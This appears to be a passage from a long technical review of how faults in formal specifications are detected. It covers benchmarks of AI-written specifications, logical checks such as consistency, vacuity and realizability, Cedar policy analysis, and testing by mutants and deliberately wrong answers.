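Suppose that *f* and *m* are both 10% and there are 1,000 translations. If 300 are wrong, the judge rejects 270 of those and 70 of the good ones, so 79% of its rejections are real errors. If only 10 are wrong, it rejects 9 of those and 99 good ones, and the share falls to 8%. The judge is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second its rejection rate is 10.8% while the translator's error rate is 1%, because most of the rejections are the judge's own mistakes.

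### Contracts for programs

Program specifications can be tested by running them on examples. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) used 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. An AI agent read each problem and wrote two formal conditions, one for valid inputs and one for correct outputs, in the language of Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The team then ran them on hidden test cases, many taken from Codeforces "hacks", which are inputs that contestants devise to break each other's programs. A specification failed if it did not compile or gave the wrong verdict on even one case, so scoring needed no human or AI judge.

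Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open models solved 21.5% to 25.5%, and many of their failures were errors of syntax rather than meaning. Each agent had 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem, so higher limits might have raised the scores.

The models could often solve problems that they specified wrongly. The team looked at 187 problems that had a single correct answer for each input and for which Codex had written a faulty specification. Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of them.

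Many of the faulty specifications accepted too much. Codex succeeded on 76.6% of the problems when the team counted only the cases that a specification should accept, and on 57.8% when the team also counted the cases that it should reject. So for nearly one problem in five, Codex's specification accepted everything it should but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong answer.

Agarwal and colleagues had Codex assess its own specifications, including 191 that compiled but had failed at least one test. Codex marked 49 of the 191 (26%) as correct. This was one model judging its own work, so the figure may not apply to an independent judge.

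GPT-5 had a similar weakness when it wrote contracts for Python functions. A contract has a precondition, which describes the inputs a function must handle, and a postcondition, which describes the result it must give. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) gave GPT-5, GPT-4o and CodeQwen 2.5 short descriptions of functions and asked for contracts. They used a verifier to check each contract against a correct program, where any reported violation is a false alarm. They also checked it against mutants, which in this study were faulty programs ChatGPT had written from the same descriptions.

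*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among GPT-5's contracts that raised no false alarm, only 39.5% rejected every mutant. The other 60.5% were too permissive, since each accepted at least one faulty program. The figure doesn't measure how permissive they were, because a contract that misses one mutant counts the same as one that misses them all.

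Richter and Wehrheim give an example from earlier work in which an AI wrote a postcondition for a function that was supposed to return the largest prime factor of a number. The postcondition required the result to be prime and to divide the number, but not to be the largest such factor. For the number 12, it would accept 2 as well as the right answer, 3. All the correct program's outputs in the test set satisfied this postcondition, so testing with correct outputs alone could not expose the fault.

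In these studies the models worked from a description of what the program should do, but in practice the code often exists already and may be wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) includes a test on faulty programs, with specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C. The researchers sorted the specifications automatically by running test cases, and compared the results with human analysis of 50 specifications from each of three models, including GPT-5.4 mini. Between a third and a half of the specifications with valid syntax were correct. About a quarter of all attempts were correct for each model.

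A good specification should make the proof fail when the program has a bug. More capable models produced more failed proofs, but many of these failed for reasons unrelated to the bug, and the share of faithful specifications did not rise in proportion.

### Models of running systems

In the studies so far, the specification had to match a text, but a formal model of existing software has to match what the software does. *SysMoBench* (2025) tested the AI models of the time on writing such formal models for eleven real systems, from simple locks in an operating system to distributed data stores such as Etcd and ZooKeeper. The AI models did well on small systems and poorly on large ones.

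The benchmark's developers later tested newer AI models and reported the results in the SIGOPS article. In these tests, agreement between the AI-written formal models and the running code averaged about 46%. The developers recorded the real system's state before and after each action, then used a model checker to test whether the formal model allowed that change. A recorded step counted as a fault if the formal model could not reproduce it. Claude's formal models of Etcd and ZooKeeper are examples of what the developers call "textbook modeling".

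A separate test checked whether each formal model had the safety and progress properties that the system should have. The average score was 41%, and scores ranged from 16% for the weakest language model to 81% for Gemini 3.1. Some of the shortfall may come from the test itself, because another language model adapted the list of properties to each specification and could have made mistakes.

Scores varied widely between systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highly on the simple locks, but only 25% overall on RedisRaft and CURP, two of the distributed systems. The scores also cover only recorded behaviour. In one run, a lock operation received no score because the system never performed it during the recording. The averages are for language models used directly. The Specula agent got full marks, so 46% was not the limit of what AI could do in 2026.

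### Can the results be combined?

| Study | What counted as a fault | Who or what judged | Whose specifications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | Server misbehaviour or a weakened guarantee | The researchers; developers confirmed or fixed nearly all | Human developers | 16 bugs in 3 systems, 2 of them in specifications |
| Zhang and colleagues | A Lean statement that compiles but means something else | Two AI judges, then human reviewers | Agent built on GPT-5.2 | 23.8% of statements |
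| Zhang and colleagues, newer models | The same | One AI judge, then two AI reviewers | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 errors among 54 rejections; accepted translations not reviewed |
| Agarwal and colleagues | A wrong verdict on any test case, or a failure to compile | Test cases | Six models, the best being Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% to 79% of problems |
| Richter and Wehrheim | Accepting at least one faulty program | A verifier | GPT-5 | 60.5% of contracts without false alarms |
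| SIGOPS | A recorded step that the formal model cannot reproduce | A model checker | Leading models of early 2026 | Average agreement about 46% |

The percentages in the last column can't be meaningfully averaged because they have different denominators. Agarwal and colleagues count every problem, but the GPT-5 result excludes contracts that raised false alarms. In the ACSL study, the share of correct specifications is "a third to a half" or "about a quarter", depending on whether those with invalid syntax are counted.

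The reported rate depends just as much on how a study defines a fault. Agarwal and colleagues test each specification on more than 200 cases on average and fail it for one wrong verdict, while the SIGOPS figure includes partial credit. Even an automatic test for an obviously bad specification can be hard to interpret. *VerusEval* (2026), another study of AI-written Verus specifications, checks for contracts that require nothing substantial. In one group of 22 contracts that met its criterion for triviality, 17 had reference contracts that met it too.

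The tasks also differ from most deployments. Contest problems and theorems are carefully worded and usually have agreed right answers, while a personnel handbook may contradict itself or leave an exception unstated. Specifications for such a domain might well be wrong more often than those in these benchmarks, but the benchmarks do not measure this.

The number of confirmed faults is a lower bound on the number in the specifications that the researchers examined. A test reveals a fault only if it exercises the faulty part, and Agarwal and colleagues found that success rates fell steadily as they added tests. Cornish and colleagues did not count a translation as faulty when their prover could not settle it, which sometimes happened. They also could not detect a translation that was true, as it should be, but said something different from the original. Faults can also go unnoticed in widely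 used specifications. In early 2017, the WPA2 handshake had no known attacks other than password guessing, but researchers published another later that year.

This reasoning applies only to confirmed faults. A judge's raw rejection rate can be too high, as it was for Zhang and colleagues' agent. People did not confirm 13 of its 67 rejections.

Newer models may have lower fault rates than the older ones tested. Of the AI results here, only Zhang and colleagues' second round covers models from the generation of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The tests of silent correction, Verus specifications, Python contracts, ACSL and system models all used earlier ones. If the improvement in translating theorems carries over to these tasks, their figures overstate how often the models of late 2026 make these mistakes. The improvement may not carry over evenly, because a textbook theorem states its conditions,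 while a formal model of ZooKeeper has to reflect details that appear only in the code.

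## Which faults can logic find in a specification on its own?

An engineer can find some faults in a specification before comparing it with the world or asking anyone what they wanted. The rules may contradict each other, require nothing, or require more than any program can do. A computer can often detect these faults from the formulas alone, or from the formulas and a model of the system. In *Specification Engineering*, a report on a September 2025 research seminar, Chechik, Kang and colleagues note that some qualities of a specification have a purely formal definition, while others also depend on an informal understanding of the domain. Logic alone can test only the qualities with a purely formal definition.

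### Rules that contradict each other

A set of rules is consistent if at least one situation satisfies all of them. To test this, an engineer gives the rules to a solver and asks for any such situation. For the two-way parental-leave rule,

eligible ⇔ isFullTime and tenureMonths ≥ 12

the solver might return an eligible full-time employee with 24 months of service.

Now suppose a colleague adds the same rule in negative form, to help readers. She means to write that staff are not eligible exactly when they are part-time or have less than 12 months of service, but she leaves out the first "not":

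eligible ⇔ not isFullTime or tenureMonths < 12

A full-time employee with 24 months of service is eligible only under the old rule, and a newcomer only under the new one. No employee can satisfy both rules, so the solver reports that the rules are inconsistent.

If nobody checks the rules for contradictions, a contradiction affects every answer. To prove that an answer follows from the rules, a checker typically has the solver search for a situation in which all the rules hold and the answer is false. If there is no such situation, the answer counts as proved. Contradictory rules can never all hold at once, so the search always finds nothing. The checker will therefore prove that a newcomer is eligible, that the same newcomer is ineligible, and anything else the chatbot tells them.

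A contradiction that affects only some cases is harder to find. Suppose that the author keeps the two-way rule and adds leave for part-time staff after three years:

not isFullTime and tenureMonths ≥ 36 ⇒ eligible

The two rules now contradict each other, but only for part-time staff with long service. The solver can still return the full-time employee with 24 months, so the rules pass the basic test. The author also has to check, for each rule, whether all the rules can hold when that rule's "if" part is true, and the new rule fails this check.

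### Conflicts between Cedar policies

Some developers write rules for AI agents in Cedar, an open-source language for stating who may do what. A Cedar policy either permits or forbids certain requests. Cedar allows a request if at least one permit matches it and no forbid does. Two policies that disagree therefore don't produce a logical contradiction, because the forbid always wins. A conflict appears instead as a policy that has no effect, or less effect than its author expected. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists four faults that a solver can find in a set of policies:

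- A permit is redundant because another permit already allows everything it allows.
- A permit has conditions that no request can meet.
- A forbid cancels everything that a permit allows.
- The policies together deny every request for some kind of action.

A solver can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a photo-sharing site lets people view a photo if they own it or if it is a public PNG or JPEG file. A developer splits this policy into three simpler rules, which permit owners, permit PNG and JPEG files, and forbid access to private files. The tool reports that the new version, though it looks equivalent, is less permissive, because the forbid rule also stops owners from viewing their private photos. When the developer moves the privacy condition into the permit rule for PNG and JPEG files, the tool proves that the old and new versions allow exactly the same requests.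 The comparison uses the old policy as its reference, so if that policy was wrong, the proof shows only that the new one is wrong in the same way.

Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, built five analyses of this kind and proved in Lean that their verdicts are correct as long as the solver is. One tests whether a policy denies everything. Torlak applies it to a policy that lets any user of a learning platform take introductory computer science courses. The analysis turns the policy into a formula, and the solver searches for a course in the "CS" category with level "100". It returns one named "Lean 101", so the policy doesn't deny everything. A demonstration tool ran about 1,500 queries on eight example applications in under half a minute. It found likely mistakes in three of these examples, which Cedar's own developers had published. In each, one policy made another redundant or left it without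 effect.

AWS offers similar checks for policies on an AI agent's tool calls, including policies that its service drafts from plain English. Under one setting, the service rejects a policy if the analysis finds it overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective. Under the other, it checks only that the policy fits the schema, which declares the tools and their inputs. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, use Cedar's analysis to find contradictions and vacuous policies, and use a language model to check whether a policy fits its source text.

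### When the request never comes

Consider the property that every request eventually leads to a grant:

always (request ⇒ eventually grant)

A property about how a system handles requests can hold just because the system never receives one, even if it would handle one wrongly. A model checker then reports success, usually without an example of the property at work. When a check fails, most model checkers produce a counterexample that an engineer can study. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* describes a growing awareness that engineers should suspect an error after a success too, because the model or the specification may be wrong.

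Beer and colleagues introduced a method for detecting vacuous success in 1997. It works as follows:

1. Check the property in the model. If it fails, there is an ordinary error to investigate.
2. If it holds, choose a part of the formula, such as "grant".
3. Replace that part with "true" or "false", whichever makes the property harder to satisfy. For "grant" this is "false", so the new property is that every request eventually leads to something impossible. It can hold only if there are no requests.
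4. Check the new property in the same model. If it still holds, "grant" made no difference, and the original property holds vacuously.
5. If the new property fails, keep the counterexample. It is a run of the system that contains a request. Since the original property holds, the same run also contains a grant, so it is an example of the property at work.

Repeating the test by replacing "request" with "true" gives the property that, at every moment, a grant will eventually come. If this holds, the system issues grants whether or not anyone asks. That may be harmless, as with traffic lights that turn green in rotation. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuous properties as ones that an engineer could strengthen without making them fail. They say such properties often signal a problem in the model, its environment or the property, but someone still has to decide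 whether there is one.

The second check takes about as much computation as the first, provided that making the chosen part true more often can only help the formula hold or can only hinder it. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) calls such formulas monotone in that part. If the same part occurs in several places, it may help in one and hinder in another, and the problem can become much harder. *LASA* (2025), which applies vacuity checks to security properties that a language model has written for chips, cites a proof that the general problem is co-NP-complete for one common logic. No known algorithm solves every case of such a problem in polynomial time.

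Replacing part of a specification with "false" also exposes other kinds of fault. If a model of a shop never issues refunds, the property "no refund exceeds the price paid" still holds after an engineer replaces the limit with "false". Lean can still prove Kimina's theorem about 3^x after the engineer replaces its conclusion with "False", because the theorem's hypothesis is impossible.

### What no rule constrains

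Vacuity detection alters the property, whereas coverage analysis alters the model to find parts of it that no property constrains. A tool changes one detail of the model, such as the value of a variable in one state, and checks all the properties again. If they all still hold, none of them depends on that detail. For example, suppose a model of a shop covers refunds and changes of address, but every property concerns refunds. The tool could alter the model so that parcels go to the wrong house after a change of address, and every property would still hold.

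A related check finds questions that a set of rules leaves open. The engineer has the solver search for two situations that match on everything the rules are supposed to depend on but differ in the result. For the one-way parental-leave rule, the solver might return two full-time employees with 3 months of service, one eligible and one not. This shows, without any access to the handbook, that the rule doesn't settle whether a new employee is eligible. Logic alone can't show whether the gap is a mistake, since some policies deliberately leave a decision to a manager.

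Coverage analysis is also limited to what the model contains. If a delivery robot's model has no pedestrians, no change to the model will show that the rules don't cover them.

### Two robots and one doorway

Rules can be consistent and still be impossible to follow. Suppose two warehouse robots, A and B, share a doorway, and a controller decides who may go through. At each step either robot may request the doorway. The specification has three rules:

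always (requestA ⇒ next grantA)

always (requestB ⇒ next grantB)

always not (grantA and grantB)

Here "next" means one step later. A solver will easily find a history that satisfies all three rules, such as one where A asks at step 1 and B at step 5. But if both robots ask at step 1, the controller must grant both requests at step 2, which the third rule forbids. The controller can't prevent the robots from asking together, so no controller can guarantee that the rules hold.

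The missing quality is realizability. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, call a specification realizable if the controller has a strategy that satisfies its guarantees against every environment behaviour that meets the assumptions. A strategy chooses the next action from what has happened so far. A consistency check tests only whether the environment and the controller could together produce one acceptable history, so it can rely on the environment to cooperate. A realizability check must also cover an environment that works against the controller within the assumptions.

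Tools for reactive synthesis, which build a controller automatically from a specification, must settle this question first. For general temporal logic, the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Many tools therefore accept only a restricted form, GR(1), whose rules specify how things start, what must always hold and what must happen again and again.

When no strategy exists, the tool can produce a counter-strategy, a way for the environment to defeat every controller. In the doorway example, the environment requests both grants at once. A tool can also search for an unrealizable core, a minimal set of rules that no controller can satisfy. Here the core is all three rules, since dropping any one makes the other two realizable. In a talk summarised by Chechik and colleagues, Shahar Maoz said that synthesis specifications are often unrealizable, but that very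 little research has tested whether such cores help people repair the specifications.

One repair is to relax the deadline so that each robot gets a grant within two steps of asking. A controller can then alternate between A and B. A vacuity check would flag the deadline rules under this controller, which issues grants without waiting for requests, but nothing is wrong. Another repair is to assume that the robots never ask at the same time. Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013), in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, automate this second kind of repair. Their algorithm analyses the counter-strategy and proposes assumptions that would exclude it, since unrealizability often results from a missing assumption.

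Both repairs pass the realizability check, but the second depends on how the robots actually behave. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that engineers may choose assumptions because they make a controller possible rather than because they describe the environment. If the robots sometimes ask at the same time, the repaired specification guarantees nothing about what happens then.

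### Winning by breaking an assumption

A synthesis tool looks for a controller that makes "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" true. A controller can do this by meeting the guarantees or by making the assumptions false.

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example set in a maze with two rows of three cells. The only way between the rows is through the middle column. A robot must keep returning to the upper-left and lower-right corners. A second robot also moves through the maze, and if it stayed in the middle column forever, the first could not keep travelling between its two corners. So the specification assumes that the second robot keeps returning to the other two corners. The obvious strategy for the first robot is to wait for the second to clear the middle and then cross.

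A synthesis tool called slugs found a different strategy. If the second robot doesn't set off at once, the first moves into the middle and stays there. If the second does cross, the first goes to the lower-left corner and stays there. Either way, the second robot can no longer visit both of its corners. This makes the assumption false, so the specification requires nothing more of the first robot and is satisfied, although neither robot is doing its rounds. Majumdar and colleagues say that tools regularly produce such strategies.

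Their remedy is to require the controller to be non-conflicting, which means that the environment must always still have some way to fulfil its assumptions about what will keep happening. In the maze, their algorithm produces the strategy of waiting and crossing. The algorithm's worst-case running time grows at the same rate as the usual method's. Adding another rule of the usual kind could not achieve the same effect, because such a rule applies to each history separately, while this requirement depends on what else could still have happened.

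*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes two related safeguards. An "assumption preserving" system never prevents the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. A "best effort" system may prevent this only where every other system that achieves the guarantees would have to as well.

Designers can also look for the danger in the specification before building a controller. Conner and colleagues use an existing test called well-separation. They remove all of the controller's duties, give it an impossible goal, and use the synthesis tool to check whether the controller can still win. Since it can't reach the goal, it can win only by making an assumption false.

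Their experiments with a simulated delivery robot show how a sensible repair can introduce this fault. The robot's moves sometimes fail, so the specification needs an assumption that they don't fail forever. The first version of this assumption was, roughly, that again and again either the robot is not attempting a move or the move succeeds. This made the specification unrealizable. The robot had to log each failure, and it was not attempting a move during that step, so the assumption held even if every move failed.

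The team then tried a version with a memory flag, which stays on from the first attempt to move until a move succeeds. The new assumption was that, again and again, either the flag is off or a move succeeds. This version was realizable, but in all 44 trials the resulting strategy contained a trap, a set of states from which the robot could never finish its delivery. In one trap, the controller kept trying to place an item and never tried to move again. No move could succeed without an attempt, so the flag stayed on and the assumption was false. The team also required the controller to keep retrying, but the trap remained because a false assumption releases the controller from that requirement too.

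Conner and colleagues recommend a specification that makes no such assumption and instead requires the controller to repeatedly either reach its goal or have an action fail. This version produced working controllers in all six of their comparisons, across four domains. However, it guarantees less, because a controller can satisfy it without ever reaching its goal if actions keep failing.

They also audit every controller after synthesis by searching its states for traps, and their software blocks any that fail from being deployed. They need the audit because well-separation tests the specification, not the controller. In a river-crossing puzzle, the test flagged specifications whose controllers then passed the audit. In the delivery task, it flagged even the recommended specifications, because of an assumption that the robot never carries two items. When the team rewrote that assumption in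 an equivalent form, the warning disappeared and the controllers stayed the same. The specifications that led to traps still triggered a separate warning. Passing the audit shows that the goal stays reachable, but not that every run reaches it.

### A limit on the wrong amount

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example rule for an agent's refund tool. The requirements are that only John can process refunds and that each refund must be $500 or less. The Cedar policy permits a refund if the username is "John" and the amount is less than 500.

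The policy is consistent, since a $200 refund by John satisfies it. Both conditions have an effect, because removing either one would let more requests through. A program can always comply by refusing every request that fails the conditions, and the policy makes no assumptions that the program could violate. But the policy disallows a refund of exactly $500, which the written requirement allows, and a solver can't detect this mistake from the policy alone.

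Suppose a shop adopts this policy to limit refunds to $500 per order. The policy only limits the amount in a single call, so an agent acting for John could refund $400 three times on the same order. Changing "less than" to "at most" would not help, since the rule limits the wrong quantity. A solver could find the mismatch by comparing the policy with a second formula that states the per-order limit, but a developer who had thought of that limit would probably have put it in the policy.

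## What do test cases and deliberately wrong answers reveal?

The refund policy that disallows exactly $500 passes every check on its logic, but a single example exposes the mistake. Someone who knows the shop's rules writes down a case, John refunding $500, and the right answer, "allow". The policy disallows the refund. This test can be run before the refund tool exists because it checks only the policy.

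A test case of this kind is a pair: an input and a correct output for it. A good specification accepts the pair, and rejects it once someone has replaced the output with a wrong one. This gives two measures:

right answers accepted = correct pairs the specification accepts ÷ all correct pairs

wrong answers rejected = altered pairs the specification rejects ÷ all altered pairs

A low first score means the specification is too strict, and a low second score means it is too permissive. Both scores are needed, since a specification that accepts everything scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and one that rejects everything scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second.

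The four employees from the parental-leave example can serve as tests. The only way to alter an answer in these tests is to switch it from "eligible" to "not eligible" or the reverse.

| Rule | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One-way, ≥ 12 | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| Two-way, > 12 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Two-way, ≥ 12 | 4/4 | 4/4 |

The one-way rule does not catch the wrong answers for the newcomer and the part-timer. The rule with "> 12" loses a point in each column on the employee with exactly 12 months.

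### The common elements of two lists

Lahiri applied this method to specifications in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. These specifications often contain phrases like "for every item", which a computer cannot always check by running them. His tool therefore replaces the program with a stub that returns one fixed output, and the verifier tries to prove that this output meets the specification.

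In one task, a program has to find the elements that two lists share. GPT-4's specification required that every item in the result be in both lists and that no item appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong", the best of three grades.

One test used the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], for which a correct result is [4, 5]. The specification accepted that result. It rejected the altered result [6], because 6 is not in the second list, but it accepted the incomplete results [4] and [5]. Its overall score for rejecting wrong answers was 0.6. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, points out that even the empty list satisfies both conditions, so a program that always returned it would pass.

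The first condition has the same fault as the one-way leave rule:

x is in the result ⇒ x is in both lists

It restricts what may appear in the result, but does not require anything to appear. The repair is to make it run both ways:

x is in the result ⇔ x is in both lists

Lahiri's tool could check 64 of the 153 specifications in the collection. The scores mostly agreed with the reviewers' labels, but at least two more specifications labeled "strong" were too permissive. One, for a program that finds the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, accepted any number at least that large. The tests also contained mistakes. In one, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125, so a correct specification failed it.

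An output altered to be wrong may also still be correct. For the two lists above, [5, 4] is as good as [4, 5]. If a tool produced it as an altered output, a correct specification would accept it and score lower. This is one reason Lahiri reports the fraction of alterations rejected instead of requiring a specification to reject them all.

The test can also list all the right answers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks for the number 4 in [1, 4, 4, 6] and returns its position. Counting from 0, positions 1 and 2 are both correct, so the test requires "1 or 2". Dafny checks the test against only the specification, not the program's code. The test fails if the specification allows any third answer, so nobody has to think of wrong ones. But a specification that allows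 one extra answer fails just like one that allows every answer.

### Altering the program or the specification

If a program already satisfies its specification, a tester can alter the program instead of the output. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that makes one small change at a time, such as deleting a step or replacing a plus with a minus. The verifier then checks each altered program, called a mutant, against the unchanged specification. If a mutant survives, meaning that it still verifies, the specification may be too permissive.

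The tool made 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs, and on average the specifications caught 82% of them. When the tool deleted the step that adds items to the result in the search for common elements, the program always returned an empty list but still verified.

Many survivors are harmless because the change did not affect what the program does. One person spent eight hours examining 284 survivors from 24 files. Of these, 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 pointed to five real weaknesses, and 50 remained unclear.

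*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) removes most of this work by looking for an input on which the original and the mutant give different results. In one example, a program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance, but the specification required only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the whole program with "return 0", which verified. It then ran both versions on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The original returned 462 and the mutant returned 0, so the two were not equivalent.

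The benchmark that supplied this specification had labelled it "strong". An AI model had written the benchmark's specifications, one strong and one weak for each problem. Silva and colleagues showed that 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in single-method files allow two different results for the same input. This is certainly a fault in the ladder problem, since the minimum number of rungs has one value, but it may not be in the common-elements problem, since the order of the elements in the result may not matter. Silva and colleagues also note that a specification that allows exactly one result can be wrong, because it may require the wrong one.

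Program mutation can also test rules that resemble a written policy. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one AI agent writes a formal specification of eligibility conditions and another writes a program for them. The study alters the conditions and flags any specification that does not adequately distinguish the altered versions. It also checks for programs that get their answer by calling the specification. Such a program satisfies the specification whatever the conditions are, so agreement between the two is not evidence that either is right.

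A tester can also make the specification more demanding without changing the program. If the program still verifies, it does something that the original specification did not require. The author may have left that requirement out by mistake, or on purpose to let other programmers do things differently.

| What the tester alters | What the tester needs | What a surviving mutant suggests | Usual false alarm |
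|---|---|---|---|
| The output | Test cases, but no program | The specification accepts a wrong answer | The altered answer is also right |
| The program | A program that verifies | The specification accepts a faulty program | The altered program behaves the same |
| The specification | A program that verifies | The program does more than the specification requires | Nobody needs the extra behaviour |

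### IronSpec

A researcher named Kemmerer proposed testing specifications in 1985, but the present practice for verified programs largely began with Goldweber, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IronSpec*. They combined three methods:

- A sanity checker reads the conditions on the output without running the verifier. It gives its most serious warning if none of the conditions mentions the input, or if none of them restricts the output. A sorting specification that requires only ascending order triggers the first warning.
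- In a "spec-testing proof", a person chooses an input and an output and tries to prove that the specification accepts or rejects them. For example, it should reject [42, 500] as the sorted version of [42, 1, 500]. If the proof fails, the person tries to prove the opposite. If that works, the specification accepts a wrong answer. If neither proof works, the verifier may just need more help.
- A mutation tool alters the specification one operator at a time. It discards versions that are no more demanding than the original and versions that have become vacuous, then runs the full proof again with each of the others.

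The team found ten faults in six verified systems built by other developers, who confirmed them. It found the first sign of five with the sanity checker, three with the spec-testing proofs and two with mutation. Two were in AWS's encryption library, where the specification would have accepted an encryption function that returned a single zero byte for every message. The library's code appeared correct, but the proof would not have protected it against a bad update.

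Mutation revealed a fault in the specification of a verified file server. For two operations, the specification accepted a version of the server that always returned an error. The server's developers already knew about this gap. Across the study's 14 specifications, some with deliberately planted faults, 61 altered versions survived, and the team judged 13 to be false alarms.

The three faults found through the spec-testing proofs all concerned QBFT, a protocol that keeps a blockchain's servers in agreement even when some are dishonest. The proof of its safety depends on a model of what a dishonest server can do. This model wrongly limited a dishonest server to copying other servers' signatures from certain types of message. It also wrongly let the server put honest servers' signatures into a proposal without having received them. The specification for creating new blocks had a related gap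 that let even an honest server start with a full set of signatures.

The overall proof succeeded because these faults cancelled out. When the team fixed one of them by lifting the restriction on copying signatures, the proof failed, and they constructed a case in which the protocol was no longer safe. This exposed the effect of another fault.

### Rewarding a model for rejecting wrong answers

The share of wrong answers that a specification rejects can also serve as a training signal. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train small language models to write specifications for existing Dafny programs.

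One example is a program that returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. An AI model supplies inputs, the program runs on them, and an AI model then proposes wrong outputs. For the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], where the right answer is 5, the wrong ones are 14 (the sum), 100 and 3. For the empty list, the wrong answer is 99.

Suppose the model being trained writes a specification that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every item. This rejects the wrong answer 3 but accepts the wrong answers 14, 100 and 99, so it scores 1/4. A better specification also requires the result of a non-empty list to be one of its items. It scores 3/4, because it still doesn't constrain the result for an empty list. A specification that verifies earns a reward of 0.5, plus up to 0.5 in proportion to this score.

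Another example shows the advantage of a graded score. The program reports whether any item in a list has a given name. The dataset's own specification required only that if the program answers "yes", there is such an item. It rejected 2 of 8 wrong answers, since it allowed the program to answer "no" every time. A model trained to improve on the dataset's specifications added the reverse condition, but only for the first item in the list, and its specification rejected 5 of 8. That specification was provably stronger than the original, so the model would have earned nothing by improving it further. The model trained on wrong answers wrote the full two-way condition, which rejected all 8.

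The overall gains were modest. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, made eight attempts at each program in the main test set. After training, the share of programs with at least one verified attempt rose from 11.2% to 16.8%, and the share of wrong answers rejected rose from 21.4% to 27.0%.

Huang and colleagues also trained a smaller model without any reward for passing the verifier. Its specifications rejected more wrong answers than those of the model trained with the full reward, but they passed the verifier less often than the smaller model's specifications had before this training. Rejecting wrong answers is easier when a specification can also reject right ones.

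This method gets all its "right" answers by running the program. If the program has a bug, the training rewards a specification that requires the buggy result. The score therefore measures how closely a specification fits the code, and only a person or a written requirement can establish whether the code does what people want.

### Two opposite faults in one specification

A single score can also hide what is wrong. Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Harness*, give the example of a Java method called changeCase, which turns a lower-case letter into a capital and a capital into a lower-case letter. It returns any other character unchanged. An AI model wrote this specification for it:

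- The caller must supply a character from "A" to "z" in the standard character order.
- If the character is a lower-case letter, the result is a capital letter.

The first condition, on the input, is too strict because it forbids callers to supply "+" or "~", which the method handles correctly. The second condition, on the result, is too permissive. It accepts "Q" as the result for "a", and it allows any result for a capital. The verifier accepted the specification with both faults.

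*Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) had proposed scoring specifications by the share of program mutants that fail verification. For changeCase there were 33 mutants, and the scores came out as follows:

| Specification | Share of mutants that fail verification |
|---|---|
| Empty (accepts everything) | 0.09 |
| The AI model's specification | 0.36 |
| The same without the condition on the input | 0.39 |
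| Exact | 0.94 |

The scores rank the specifications correctly, but they are hard to interpret individually. The exact specification cannot score 1 because two of the 33 mutants behave just like the original. The empty specification should score 0, but the prover could not establish a range check in some mutants, and the score counts that as a detection. Removing the condition on the input completely repairs one of the two faults but raises the score by only 0.03, which is one more mutant, also counted as detected only because of the range check.

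Lahiri's 2024 tool also counted a failed proof as a rejection. He argued that this was usually safe, because the verifier had just proved the same statement for the right answer and only one value had changed. Misu and colleagues instead have the verifier attempt two proofs for each test, one that the specification accepts the case and one that the specification rejects it. If neither succeeds within the time limit, they do not count the case.

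They also report four separate scores: how often the output condition accepts right results, how often it rejects wrong ones, how often the input condition accepts valid inputs, and how often it rejects invalid ones. For changeCase, a low score for rejecting wrong results would point to a problem in the output condition, and a low score for accepting valid inputs would point to one in the input condition.

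The team tested 14,934 specifications this way, all accepted by a verifier and most written by language models. Only 35.6% accepted at least three-quarters of the right results and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Houdini, an older tool that proposes conditions from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes, did worst. The verifier accepted its specifications for 94.2% of the methods in one benchmark, but only about 2% of the methods got a specification that met both thresholds. Houdini's input conditions usually excluded every valid input, which made the specification vacuous.

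The scores also helped AI agents write better specifications. On tests it had not seen, OpenAI's coding agent Codex met both thresholds for 60% of that benchmark's tasks when it could use only the verifier, and for 75% when it could also see the four scores. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62%, but fewer of its specifications verified, because a more demanding specification is harder to prove.

These scores are approximations. Two doctoral students judged 100 of the specifications as adequate or inadequate, and the thresholds matched their judgements on 67. For the 55 specifications that also had the older mutant score, that score was closer to the students' ratings of how much wrong behaviour a specification excluded. It may therefore be better for comparing specifications, although it does not identify which condition to repair.

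### Faults that nobody put in the tests

These scores all depend on the test cases and alterations that someone chose. As Dai and colleagues point out, rejecting a mutant shows only that the specification rejects at least one particular wrong output. If the people who write a specification also choose the mutants, they may overlook the same mistake in both.

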